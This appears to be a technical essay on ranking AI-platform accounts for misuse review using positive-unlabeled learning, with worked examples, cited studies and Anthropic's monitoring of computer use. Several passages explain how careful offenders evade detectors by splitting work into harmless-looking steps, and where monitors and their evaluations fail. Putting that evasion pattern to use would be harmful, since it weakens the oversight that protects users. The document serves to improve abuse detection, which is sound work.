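Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts, one of the largest sets of investigated cases that an AI company has described. The accounts had to pass two filters. First, Anthropic's automated safeguards or its investigators had to notice them between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers then kept those with enough detail to map the activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. An offender who asked a few careful questions and left would probably have passed neither filter. The accounts are therefore not a random sample of attackers, and the researchers state that they are only a subset of the accounts Anthropic investigated and banned.

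Four in five of the accounts in the study misused Claude Code, which may be because attackers prefer it, but long coding sessions may also leave more evidence and so be easier to detect and describe. The median account used 16 techniques, which could be high partly because accounts with thin records were less likely to enter the study. The share of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. In the formula, a change in e(x) can have the same effect on the confirmed cases as a change in the offenders.

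Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and that more sophisticated actors may go elsewhere to avoid monitoring. This limits what the study can show about attackers in general. It matters less for Anthropic's detector, which only has to find offenders on Anthropic's service.

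The most useful warning from Guru and colleagues is that the highest-risk actors "often appear ordinary" in the type and number of techniques they use. A suspected state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many, and several low-risk actors used more. Across all 832 accounts in the study, the correlation between risk score and number of techniques was only 0.27. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built a system in which Claude Code ran attack tools and chose many of the next steps itself.

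This comparison was among banned attackers, though, and did not include ordinary customers. Thirty attack techniques would be very strange in the account of someone who drafts emails. The finding shows that a detector that counts techniques would rank GTG-1002 level with dozens of medium-risk actors and below several low-risk ones, but it doesn't show that the most dangerous actors are hard to tell from innocent users. Training on cases chosen for their detail about techniques may lead a detector to count techniques in this way.

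### How a biased list misleads a detector

Suppose the hypothetical platform's 1,000 bad actors fall into two groups. The conspicuous ones openly ask for malware, and the company's existing filters catch many of them. The careful ones split their work into steps that look harmless, and investigators find very few of them. Some innocent customers also use the system in each of these ways.

| | Conspicuous pattern | Careful pattern | All other accounts |
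|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 8,000 | 3,000 | 9,989,000 |
| Bad actors' accounts | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Confirmed cases | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| P(bad given the pattern) | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| e(x), chance that a bad actor is a confirmed case | 22.5% | 1.7% | – |
| P(labeled given the pattern) | 1.1% | 0.33% | 0% |

An account with the careful pattern is four times as likely as a conspicuous one to belong to a bad actor, but less than a third as likely to have a label. A model trained to predict labels therefore ranks the conspicuous accounts first. Reviewers with time for 2,000 new accounts would find about 78 bad actors by following this ranking, and about 395 by reviewing accounts with the careful pattern instead.

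The company's own test would not reveal the mistake. About 45 of the 50 held-back cases have the conspicuous pattern, so a detector that flags all the conspicuous accounts and none of the careful ones appears to have a recall of 90%. It actually catches 400 of the 1,000 offenders, a recall of 40%. Every offender the reviewers then confirm has the conspicuous pattern, so conspicuous cases make up an even larger share of the next training set.

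If the company knew e(x), it could correct the imbalance. Bekker and colleagues explain that a confirmed case with labeling probability e(x) represents 1/e(x) positives, including itself. Each conspicuous case would count for about 4.4 bad actors and each careful case for 60, which recovers the true totals of 400 and 600. But the correction is fragile when it rests on ten cases. If investigators had found seven careful offenders, the estimate for that group would have been 420 instead of 600. If they had found none, there would be nothing to weight, and the careful pattern would look no more suspicious than other activity on the platform.

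Finding e(x) is the hard part. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that e(x) is known when someone understands the selection process, as when a hospital tests patients according to a protocol. An AI company knows its own detectors' rules, but not why one scam victim complains and another doesn't. The company can instead assume that e(x) depends on only a few features, group accounts by those features, and treat SCAR as true within each group. With 100 confirmed cases, four ways of accessing the model and five kinds of harm, each group has five cases on average.

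Bekker and Davis found that wrongly assuming SCAR made classifiers worse, and that a method that estimates e(x) along with the classifier could still learn good ones. In their datasets, positives made up between 9.6% and 76% of the examples. Bad actors make up only 0.01% of the hypothetical platform's accounts, so these results are better evidence for the principle of accounting for e(x) than for any particular estimate.

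Kumagai and colleagues instead rearrange the formula to give e(x) as P(labeled | x) divided by P(bad | x). A company could then calculate e(x) for each confirmed case if it had a rating of how likely an account with those features is to be bad. They proved that, for ranking accounts, the ratings need not be accurate probabilities as long as a higher rating always means a higher probability. They suggest alert severity and risk scores as possible sources, but a risk score like the one Guru and colleagues designed could fail to meet this condition. It measures how concerning an account is, so someone who invents an exploit by accident can score higher than a deliberate but clumsy fraudster.

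### Testing for biased selection

A direct test of SCAR would compare the confirmed cases with all bad actors, which nobody can do. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, build a substitute for the missing group. Applied to the running example, their test works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the 100 confirmed cases from the unlabeled accounts.
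2. Combine the confirmed cases with the 900 unlabeled accounts that score highest. These 1,000 accounts stand in for all the bad actors.
3. Give each of the 1,000 a pretend label with a probability of 10%, and measure how much the accounts with pretend labels differ from the whole set. Repeat this 300 times.
4. Measure how much the real confirmed cases differ from the set. If fewer than 5% of the random draws differ as much, reject SCAR.

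The version they recommend compares the two groups one feature at a time. On seven real datasets, it wrongly rejected SCAR no more often than the intended 5%. When the researchers made labeling depend mildly on a single feature, the test detected the bias in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. With a stronger bias, it did so in 57% to 100% of runs. A company whose data pass the test therefore can't conclude that SCAR holds. Teisseyre and colleagues consider missing a bias potentially more serious than wrongly rejecting SCAR, because methods designed for biased selection still work when SCAR is true, while methods that assume SCAR may fail when it is false.

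The second step is especially weak when offenders are rare. In the example with two patterns, the 900 highest-scoring accounts would all have the conspicuous pattern, but only about 35 would belong to bad actors. The test would then compare confirmed offenders with mostly innocent people, so a rejection would be weak evidence against SCAR. Teisseyre and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they overestimated the base rate, which the test needs as an input. The set then included too many innocent accounts, and the test often wrongly rejected SCAR more than 5% of the time.

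The substitute set also consists of accounts that resemble the confirmed cases, so it excludes offenders who look nothing like them. No test of visible features can detect selection that depends on something the company didn't record. Teisseyre and colleagues consider it impossible to model such data unless the missing variables become available.

### Several sources and a record for each case

Comparing cases from different sources is a cruder check, but it needs no estimate of the base rate. Suppose 70% of the offenders found by the company's own filters wrote malware, but 20% of those reported by outsiders did. If both groups are large enough to rule out chance, they can't both be random samples of the same bad actors, so SCAR is false for at least one source. Finding that the groups are similar would be weaker evidence for SCAR, because both sources can miss the same people.

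Sources are most useful if they miss different cases. Anthropic notes that it may see an influence operation on Claude while the operators are still building it, whereas a social media company usually sees it once the content is circulating. Tips from social media companies will therefore overrepresent operations that reached the public, and an AI company's filters will overrepresent those that resemble its earlier cases. If one tip leads investigators to 20 linked accounts, the company should count them as one independent discovery.

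The company can also collect confirmed cases by investigating accounts it picks at random. This is impractical across the whole platform, where 10,000 investigations would turn up about one bad actor, but it can be practical within a suspicious group. A random sample of 200 unlabeled accounts with the careful pattern would contain about 39 bad actors, nearly four times as many as investigators had found there before. Because the accounts were picked at random, these cases would also be a fair sample of the careful offenders, as long as the investigators recognize the offenders they examine.

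None of this works unless the company records how it found each case, which is difficult to reconstruct later. The record should contain:

- the first signal and where it came from, including the version of any detector involved
- the unit that the label applies to, and any linked accounts
- the criteria that the investigators applied and how certain they were
- the dates of the misuse, since offenders change their methods

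The company can then report its results by source. Suppose 40 of the 50 held-back cases came from an older filter and ten from outside tips, and the new detector flags all 40 of the first group and five of the second. The overall figure is 45 out of 50, the same 90% as before, but the detector caught only half of the offenders that the company's own systems had not found first. With only ten cases, that estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. It is still a better guide than the overall figure to how the detector would do on offenders whom the old filter misses.

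## Training a model to rank accounts without known innocent ones

The hypothetical company now has 50 confirmed cases for training and wants a model that scores every account, so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious ones. The company needs to describe each account in a form that lets a model compare it with others. It also needs a way to learn from unlabeled accounts even though 900 of them belong to bad actors.

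### From conversations to evidence about an account

One conversation seldom shows what an account is for. Someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic handles this for "computer use", a feature that lets Claude operate a computer:

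1. A language model condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of words long, into a few hundred words on the user's intent and any real-world outcome.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a second summary of how that person uses the system. It cites the interactions that support its conclusions.
3. The model gives the user a harm grade, following written definitions and examples.
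4. An employee reads the summary of any user with a worrying grade. If it points to a violation, the employee checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98% complete enough. At 96%, an account with 200 interactions would have about eight inaccurate summaries. Sumers and colleagues give no such figure for summaries of a user's overall behavior, which they call harder to measure because they involve more inference. They checked the harm grades against reviewers' judgments and adjusted the model's instructions to improve the grades.

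The grades come from written definitions, and Sumers and colleagues do not describe a positive-unlabeled model. The definitions don't have to list every harm, because the model is also told to flag anything overtly harmful. For example, it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions did not cover. A company could use the grade as one input to a ranking model, along with facts such as how many remote computers the account probed, and use the confirmed cases to learn how much weight to give each input.

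Anyone training the model would have to prepare confirmed and unlabeled accounts in the same way. If investigators wrote the descriptions of the confirmed cases and software wrote the rest, the model could learn to recognize investigators' prose. A banned account's history also ends at the ban, so the model could learn to rank accounts with short histories higher. Using the same software to describe every account and comparing equal periods of activity would avoid both problems.

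### Treating unlabeled accounts as innocent

The simplest method is to mark the confirmed cases as bad and everyone else as innocent, and then to train an ordinary classifier. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that under SCAR this still puts accounts in the right order. The chance that an account has a label is its chance of being bad times e(x), and SCAR makes e(x) the same number *c* for every bad actor:

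P(labeled | x) = c × P(bad | x)

The company's training data contain 950 bad actors' accounts, of which 50 are labeled, so *c* is 5.3%. A perfect classifier would give an account with a 40% chance of being bad a score of 2.1%, and one with a 4% chance a score of 0.21%. All the scores are too low by the same factor, so the accounts are still in the correct order, which is enough for reviewers who only need to know where to start. But even an account that is certainly bad would score only 5.3%, so the usual cut-off of 50% would flag nobody. To turn scores into probabilities, the company has to divide them by *c*, which Elkan and Noto estimate from the average score of confirmed cases held back from training.

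They also propose a second method, which counts each unlabeled account as partly bad and partly innocent. If *g* is the account's score, the weight on "bad" is

w = ((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g))

In the example, (1 − *c*) / *c* is 18, so the second round of training counts an unlabeled account with a score of 1% as 18% bad and 82% innocent. Elkan and Noto tested both methods on 2,453 known positive protein records and 4,906 unlabeled ones. They had checked the unlabeled records by hand and found 348 more positives. Both methods beat the best earlier method, but positives made up 7% of those unlabeled records, compared with 0.009% of the company's unlabeled accounts.

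A model can still rank accounts correctly if SCAR is false. Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, the "probabilistic gap", under which the positives that look least like negatives are the most likely to have labels. The chance that a bad account gets caught then rises with the chance that an account is bad, so the product of the two, which is the chance of having a label, ranks accounts correctly. The careful offenders described earlier violate this assumption, because accounts that behave like theirs are more likely to be bad than conspicuous accounts but less likely to have a label.

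The 900 wrong "innocent" labels also have little effect on how the model ranks those two groups. Removing every undiscovered offender from the unlabeled accounts would raise the share of accounts with labels from 1.13% to 1.17% for the conspicuous pattern and from 0.33% to 0.41% for the careful one. The model would still wrongly rank the conspicuous accounts first, so removing those offenders does not fix the mistake that biased selection causes.

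### Counting errors without innocent examples

Another family of methods corrects the quantity that the classifier tries to minimize. Training usually minimizes the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answers are. Computing it normally takes examples of both classes:

risk = α × (loss on bad accounts) + (1 − α) × (loss on innocent accounts)

The company has no confirmed innocent accounts for the second term. But the whole pool is a mixture of bad and innocent accounts, so the company can treat everyone as innocent, add up the loss, and subtract the part that comes from bad actors. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, write the resulting formula, which du Plessis and colleagues had developed earlier, as

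risk = α × R_P⁺ + R_U⁻ − α × R_P⁻

R_P⁺ is the average loss on confirmed cases, whose right answer is "bad". R_P⁻ is the average loss on the same cases if their right answer were "innocent", and R_U⁻ is the average loss on the pool if everyone in it were innocent.

The formula is easier to follow if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 10,799 accounts. Suppose the company knows that there are 1,000 bad actors and estimates from its confirmed cases that the detector misses 20% of them. The first term is the 200 missed bad actors. The second is the 10,799 flags, which would all be mistakes if everyone were innocent. The third subtracts the 800 correct flags. The total is 10,199 mistakes, which equals the 200 missed bad actors plus the 9,999 innocent accounts flagged. The company can calculate this total without knowing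 which flags were wrong, but it has to supply α, and its confirmed cases have to represent all bad actors.

The minus sign causes trouble with flexible models such as neural networks, which can memorize their training data. A model that flagged the 50 training cases and nobody else would appear to miss no offenders and make no false flags, and the formula would then subtract 1,000 correct flags that it never made. The estimate would be −1,000 mistakes, and training would reward the model for memorizing. Kiryo and colleagues pointed out that the last two terms together estimate the loss on innocent accounts, which can't be negative, so they set a floor of zero:

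risk = α × R_P⁺ + max(0, R_U⁻ − α × R_P⁻)

When the second part falls below zero on a batch of training data, their algorithm adjusts the model in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorizing. They tested this by training a network to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. With the original formula, the loss kept falling on the training data but rose on new digits. With the floor, the network ended with the lowest loss on new digits of the networks compared, including one trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones.

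About half of those digits were positive. Both formulas have another weakness when positives are rare: they accurately estimate a quantity that a company shouldn't minimize. By this measure, as with overall accuracy, a detector that flags nobody looks better than one with 80% recall, with 1,000 mistakes against 10,199. The detector with 80% recall comes out ahead only if a missed offender counts for more than about 12.5 wrong flags. A company that uses these formulas for rare offenders therefore has to give the bad class more weight than its true share. This increases the influence of the 50 cases on training but doesn't add any information to them.

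The formulas also assume that the unlabeled data are a sample of the whole population. In a company's records, the confirmed cases are taken out of the same pool as everyone else, so the remaining pool has slightly too few offenders. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that this mismatch lowered the original formula's accuracy on a set of small photographs from 86% to 80%. They fix this by putting the confirmed cases back into the pool when computing the loss on it. The drop in accuracy grew with the number of labeled positives, so it would probably be small for a company that had caught only a tenth of its offenders, but the fix takes almost no extra work.

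### Choosing which unlabeled accounts to train on

Two-step methods first look for unlabeled accounts that are almost certainly innocent, then train an ordinary classifier on these and the confirmed cases. To find such accounts, the company can hide some confirmed cases, called "spies", among the unlabeled accounts and train a first classifier to separate the remaining confirmed cases from the mixture. The company knows the spies are bad, so their scores show how undiscovered offenders are likely to score. Unlabeled accounts that score below nearly all the spies become the "reliable negatives" used to train the second classifier.

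This works poorly with few confirmed cases, as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* points out. If the company used 10 of its 50 cases as spies, the one or two lowest-scoring spies would determine the cut-off for ten million accounts. There is also little to gain, because 99.99% of unlabeled accounts are innocent. And the first step discards unlabeled accounts that score like the spies. Most of these belong to innocent people whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers, and the final classifier has to learn to tell these people from offenders.

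Bagging, which averages many models, makes better use of the rarity of bad actors. Each model trains on all the confirmed cases and a different random sample of unlabeled accounts, which it treats as innocent. A sample of 5,000 would contain no bad actor about 64% of the time, so most models would train without any offender mislabeled as innocent. But each sample would also contain only about four accounts with the conspicuous pattern, too few to teach the model how innocent people with that pattern differ from offenders. The company could use larger samples, or deliberately include more of the innocent-looking accounts that earlier models scored highly. Including more of those accounts would make them look less suspicious than they are, so the company would have to correct the scores for the uneven sampling.

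Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Positive Unlabeled Learning*, add that the models in bagging all train on the same positives, so they tend to make the same mistakes and averaging them helps less. Their alternative, ProbTagging, temporarily tags each unlabeled record as positive with a probability equal to the share of its nearest neighbors that are known positives. They repeat the random tagging 50 times, train a model on each version and average the results. But with only 50 confirmed cases among ten million accounts, few accounts would have a confirmed case among their 20 or so nearest neighbors.

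### Learning from the confirmed cases alone

One-class models ignore the unlabeled accounts, which usually makes them less accurate. Bagirov, Ivanov and Shpilman (2022) compared them with positive-unlabeled methods in *Improving State-of-the-Art in One-Class Classification by Leveraging Unlabeled Data* to find out when ignoring unlabeled data helps. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests that treated one category of photograph as the known class, leading positive-unlabeled methods averaged 0.83 to 0.84, while one-class models that had not learned from other labeled photographs averaged 0.68 to 0.76.

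One-class models did better in some tests where the unlabeled data were misleading. In one, the known class was birds, the other pictures in the unlabeled data were of airplanes and cars, and the researchers then tested the models on cats, deer and dogs. The positive-unlabeled methods fell to about 0.51, no better than guessing, while a simple one-class model scored 0.75. When the researchers swapped the animals and the vehicles, the one-class model scored 0.47 and the positive-unlabeled methods 0.62, so a change in the negatives does not always favor one-class models. Positive-unlabeled methods also did poorly when there were few unlabeled examples or when more than about 90% of them were positive.

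An AI company has millions of unlabeled accounts, nearly all of them innocent, so the only likely problem is a change in the innocent accounts. This could happen if the company launched a product that attracted new kinds of customers. The company could then retrain on a fresh sample of accounts, which requires no new labels.

One-class models are especially weak when the known class contains several different kinds of member, because many of them draw a single boundary around all the known examples and whatever lies between the groups. When Bagirov and colleagues increased the known class from one kind of vehicle to four, the simple one-class model's AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while a leading positive-unlabeled method's rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Bad actors are similarly varied. A boundary drawn around both extortionists who write malware and fraudsters who write polite emails could easily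 include an innocent software developer who writes a lot of emails.

### Tests on rare positives

According to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Imbalanced Data* (2021), it was still unclear whether existing methods worked when one class was much larger than the other. Jiang and colleagues had tested several on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492, or about one in 580, were fraudulent. They hid the labels of half the frauds in the training data. ProbTagging reached an AUC of 0.976, bagging 0.968, a two-step method 0.965, Elkan and Noto's method 0.961, and the non-negative formula only 0.892. They explain that the few positives contribute too little to the non-negative formula's estimated loss for it to be accurate.

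These AUCs are less impressive than they look. If a detector had an AUC of 0.961 on the hypothetical platform, the average bad actor would rank below about 390,000 innocent accounts. A few offenders with very low scores could account for much of that average, so the AUC doesn't show whether the 2,000 top-ranked accounts, which reviewers might check, include many offenders. Jiang and colleagues also tested the methods on bank customers who might want a savings card, about one in 270 of whom had taken one. None ranked these customers well, and the best scored about 0.61 on a measure similar to AUC. Elkan and Noto's method was within 0.005 of the best on each of the three datasets.

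*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* used a more suitable measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores only the base rate. The paper used 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of the records were positive and kept the labels of a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the positives.

| Method | 25% of positives labeled | 75% of positives labeled |
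|---|---|---|
| Treating unlabeled records as negative, boosted trees | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Non-negative formula, neural network | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Non-negative formula, boosted trees | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Two-step method, boosted trees | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Formula with focal loss, boosted trees | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Random forest adapted to rare positives | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| All labels known, boosted trees | 0.65 | 0.65 |

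Boosted trees and random forests combine many decision trees, which sort records through a series of yes-or-no questions. Focal loss, which the researchers added to the non-negative formula, shifts weight toward examples the model gets wrong. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)³, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. An example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 0.1% of its weight, while one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 73%.

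Using trees instead of a neural network raised the non-negative formula's score from 0.12 to 0.43, far more than any difference among the corrected methods that used trees. Jiang and colleagues used a linear model or a neural network with the non-negative formula but trees with Elkan and Noto's method, so some of the gap they found probably came from the type of model.

The table also shows that treating unlabeled records as negative can make a model much worse. Elkan and Noto's proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a classifier that has learned the true probabilities, and a flexible model with few labels does not learn them. At 25% labeled, there are three hidden positives for every known one, and boosted trees can learn to separate individual known positives from their hidden neighbors. The method worked well on the credit card data, but there was only one hidden fraud for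 every known one, and there were more known frauds to learn from. The hypothetical company has 18 hidden offenders for every one in its training set. They are a tiny share of the unlabeled accounts, but a flexible model trained on all of those accounts could still learn to treat the known offenders as exceptions. Bagging on random samples or using a simpler model would reduce that risk.

The shortage of confirmed cases is harder to fix. Suppose the company describes each account with 1,000 yes-or-no features that are unrelated to crime, each true of 1% of accounts. By chance alone, about 14 of them would be true of at least three of the 50 training cases, and so would seem at least six times as common among bad actors as among everyone else. A model with many inputs would treat some of these coincidences as evidence. The company could limit the model to a few dozen features that investigators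 have reason to think relevant, but it might then leave out a sign that nobody expected.

### Comparing methods without known negatives

Many published results for positive-unlabeled methods depend on known negatives, which a company would not have. Wang and colleagues compared 17 algorithms on two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of letters. They found that many researchers had chosen their algorithms' settings using held-out data that contained known negatives. They then chose the settings in three ways, one using the true labels and two using only positive and unlabeled data.

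No algorithm won on every dataset and measure, and some of the older, simpler methods did well. Most algorithms lost little accuracy when their settings were chosen without true labels. The non-negative formula, with the confirmed cases put back into the pool, reached 86% accuracy on one task with any of the three ways of choosing settings. But Holistic-PU fell from 82% to 50%, no better than chance, because its settings could not be chosen well without known negatives, so a company that lacks them could not rely on its published accuracy.

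Two measures need no known negatives, but one of them, "proxy accuracy", is unsuitable for rare offenders. It scores a detector on flagging confirmed cases and on not flagging the pool, and weights the confirmed cases by twice the base rate, α. When offenders are rare, that weight is so small that the measure favors a detector that flags nobody, as ordinary accuracy does. The other measure, "proxy AUC", is the chance that a held-back confirmed case ranks above a random unlabeled account. The company can compute it without knowing α, and Wang and colleagues proved that, on average, the model with the higher proxy AUC also has the higher true AUC. But the proof assumes that the held-back cases represent all bad actors, and with 50 such cases, proxy AUC could not reliably separate two models of similar quality.

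The two classes in these tests appear to have been about equal in size, so the results don't show which algorithm would work best when offenders are rare. They do give a company good reason to start with a simple method and to distrust small differences between published scores.

### Uses against bots and payment fraud

*Botcha* (Dhamnani, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) applied positive-unlabeled learning to bots on shopping websites, with humans as the positive class. The researchers, most of them at Adobe, could recognize some humans because they had bought something, while bots kept changing to avoid recognition. In a week of traffic from one website, they labeled as human the 6% of 6 million sessions that belonged to identified buyers. Since buyers are not a random sample of human visitors, the researchers developed methods that allow for biased labels.

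They tested these methods on public records of network traffic, about half of which came from attacks. When they labeled only the legitimate sessions that were easiest to recognize, Elkan and Noto's method had an AUC of 0.757 and their own most flexible method had 0.897. When they labeled legitimate sessions at random, Elkan and Noto's method did slightly better, with 0.792 against 0.765. A website would probably set the cut-off to let through 99% of legitimate sessions. At that setting, the flexible method's precision in the first test was only slightly higher than Elkan and Noto's, at 72.4% against 71.9%.

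An AI company could also start from accounts it trusts, such as long-standing business customers, and look for bad actors among the rest. But innocent accounts would then be the positive class and make up 99.99% of the unlabeled accounts, and Bagirov and colleagues found that positive-unlabeled methods struggle when nearly all the unlabeled examples are positive. Botcha avoided this problem because bots made up a large share of the traffic.

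Ant Financial, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, faced a problem closer to an AI company's, because some customers make fake purchases to turn credit into cash and no victim reports them. *Using AI for Mobile Wallet Fraud Prevention*, a HackerNoon article by Alibaba's technology team, describes how Ant Financial combined a two-step method with active learning, in which the model selects the cases that experts label next. In each round, the model selected transactions it was unsure about, grouped similar ones together and sent experts the most uncertain from each group. Experts marked a transaction as fraudulent only if they were confident, and the rest went back to the unlabeled set.

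In one test, experts checked samples from the highest-scoring 5% of transactions and agreed with the two-step model 70% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary classifier and for Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector. According to the article, the full system found three times as many cash-outs as Isolation Forest at the same accuracy. The article gives no sample sizes, and the team drew its test samples unevenly, so the 70% may not hold for ordinary traffic. An AI company could not expect a similar figure either. The highest-scoring 5% of accounts on the hypothetical platform would number 500,000, and even if they included all 1,000 bad actors, precision would be only 0.2%.

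Active learning is still promising for a company with so few cases, but findings differ on which accounts experts should check. Ant Financial chose those its model was unsure about. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), an earlier study of credit card fraud found that checking the transactions most likely to be fraudulent improved the model most, while more recent work favors some forms of uncertainty. When offenders are very rare, checking the highest scores has an advantage, because an account the model is unsure about is almost always innocent and adds nothing to the 50 cases. But, as with the conspicuous pattern, reviewers then keep finding offenders like those they already know. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* recommends that investigators also search for fraud themselves, especially when it is very rare or when offenders use several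 unrelated methods.

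## Estimating how many bad actors there are

The hypothetical company can rank its accounts without knowing how many belong to bad actors. But it needs that number, α, to use the corrected training formulas and to work out how many of its flags are right. Knowing α would also let the company see whether its 100 confirmed cases are most of the bad actors or a small fraction of them. It can't tell from its records alone, because a short list of cases could mean that there are few bad actors or that most haven't been detected.

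### Why the records fit many answers

The accounts' behavior seems to offer a way out. If SCAR holds, the confirmed cases show how bad actors behave, so the company could measure how much of that behavior the whole pool contains. The pool is a mixture of two groups:

behavior in the pool = α × (behavior of bad actors) + (1 − α) × (behavior of innocent users)

The company can observe the behavior of all its users, and the confirmed cases stand in for the bad actors, but it has no confirmed innocent accounts. Records that fit a platform with 1,000 bad actors therefore fit one with 500 just as well, if the other 500 accounts belong to innocent people who behave in the same ways. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that every value of α, the share of users who are bad actors, fits the records from just above zero up to a maximum,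 α*. A share above α* would require a negative number of innocent users for some kinds of behavior.

A method that uses only these records can therefore estimate α* but not α. The two differ if some innocent users behave like the full range of bad actors:

α* = α + (1 − α) × (share of innocent users who behave like bad actors)

If one innocent user in 10,000 looks like a bad actor, α* on the hypothetical platform corresponds to about 2,000 bad actors, twice the true number. On a platform where 10% of accounts belonged to bad actors, the same share of look-alikes would raise the estimate only to 10.009%. Collecting more accounts or confirmed cases does not reduce this overestimate.

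### Assumptions that fix the number

The company can treat the maximum as the true figure only if it assumes something about its innocent users. Bekker and Davis list four such assumptions, from strongest to weakest. The first is that the classes do not overlap, meaning no innocent user ever behaves like a bad actor. This is false for AI users, since real security testers, for example, send much the same requests as the extortionist who used Claude Code.

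A company can estimate the number of bad actors if some region of the data, defined by particular feature values, contains only bad actors. Researchers call this region a positive subdomain or anchor set. It might consist of accounts that have both extracted a firm's customer records and drafted a ransom demand to that firm. Under SCAR, the share of the region's accounts that are confirmed cases equals the label frequency, *c*. If the region held 50 accounts and five were confirmed cases, *c* would be 10%, and the company's 100 confirmed cases would imply 1,000 bad actors. Such a region is hard to find because legitimate work can resemble most crimes. A security firm hired to rehearse an extortion attack might also extract its client's records and draft a ransom demand.

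Bekker and Davis call the next assumption a "positive function". Under this assumption, any rule can define the region, including a threshold on a model's score, so the company does not have to describe the region in words.

The weakest assumption is irreducibility. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines it, in effect, as the condition that innocent users' behavior is not a mixture that includes bad actors' behavior. It fails if everything bad actors do also occurs among innocent users at some minimum rate, however low. Security testers, fraud researchers and crime novelists could together come close to creating that overlap. Even where irreducibility holds, it may not help much in practice, because in the worst case an estimate approaches the truth arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate, as Garg, Wu and colleagues note in *Mixture Proportion Estimation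 and PU Learning* (2021).

### An upper bound from any detector

The company can put a ceiling on the number of bad actors without assuming anything about innocent users. As in the precision formula, the flag rate has two parts:

flag rate = α × recall + (1 − α) × false positive rate

The second term can't be negative, so α × recall can't exceed the flag rate:

α ≤ flag rate / recall

The bound holds for any detector at any threshold. To compute it, the company counts its flags and estimates recall from the held-back cases, without needing to know which flags are wrong. The table applies the bound at four settings of an invented detector, and its third column shows values the company could not see.

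| Threshold | Flags | Innocent accounts flagged | Recall | Largest possible number of bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 10,000,000 | 9,999,000 | 100% | 10,000,000 |
| Loose | 10,799 | 9,999 | 80% | 13,500 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 1,000 | 50% | 3,000 |
| Strict | 210 | 10 | 20% | 1,050 |

The bound exceeds the true count of 1,000 by the number of innocent accounts flagged divided by recall. At the strict threshold, this excess is 50. Strict thresholds therefore give tighter bounds, but only if the detector flags almost no innocent accounts. At 20% recall, the bound is within 10% of the true count only if the detector flags at most 20 of the 9,999,000 innocent accounts, or about one in 500,000.

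The strict threshold also makes recall hard to estimate precisely. It catches 10 of the 50 held-back cases, which gives an estimated recall of 20% with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Dividing the 210 flags by those two limits gives a bound between about 640 and 1,900. The loose threshold catches 40 of the 50 cases, which gives a narrower range in relative terms, from about 12,200 to 16,100, but that whole range is more than ten times too high.

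Trying many thresholds and keeping the lowest upper bound favors thresholds where the held-back cases happened to score well. Suppose the detector's top 30 accounts are all bad actors, out of 1,000 in total, so the true recall is 3%. About one time in 16, four or more of the 50 held-back cases would score that high by luck. Four would put the estimated recall at 8% and the upper bound at 375.

Biased confirmed cases can also push the bound below the true number of bad actors, and more test cases would not help. In the earlier example, the platform has 400 conspicuous bad actors and 600 careful ones, but 90% of the confirmed cases are conspicuous. Suppose the 210 flags include half of the conspicuous bad actors and none of the careful ones. True recall is 20%, but recall among the confirmed cases is 45%, so the bound is about 470. A company that relied on it would conclude that it had already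 confirmed a fifth of its bad actors, when it had confirmed a tenth.

### How the main estimators work

Elkan and Noto estimated *c* as the average score of the held-back cases, without looking for a region that holds only bad actors. They then divided the share of labeled accounts by *c* to get α. Each score should equal *c* × P(bad | x), and their proof sets P(bad | x) to 1 because every held-back case is known to be bad. But P(bad | x) is the share of bad actors among all accounts with the same features, *x*, so it equals 1 only if no innocent account shares those features.

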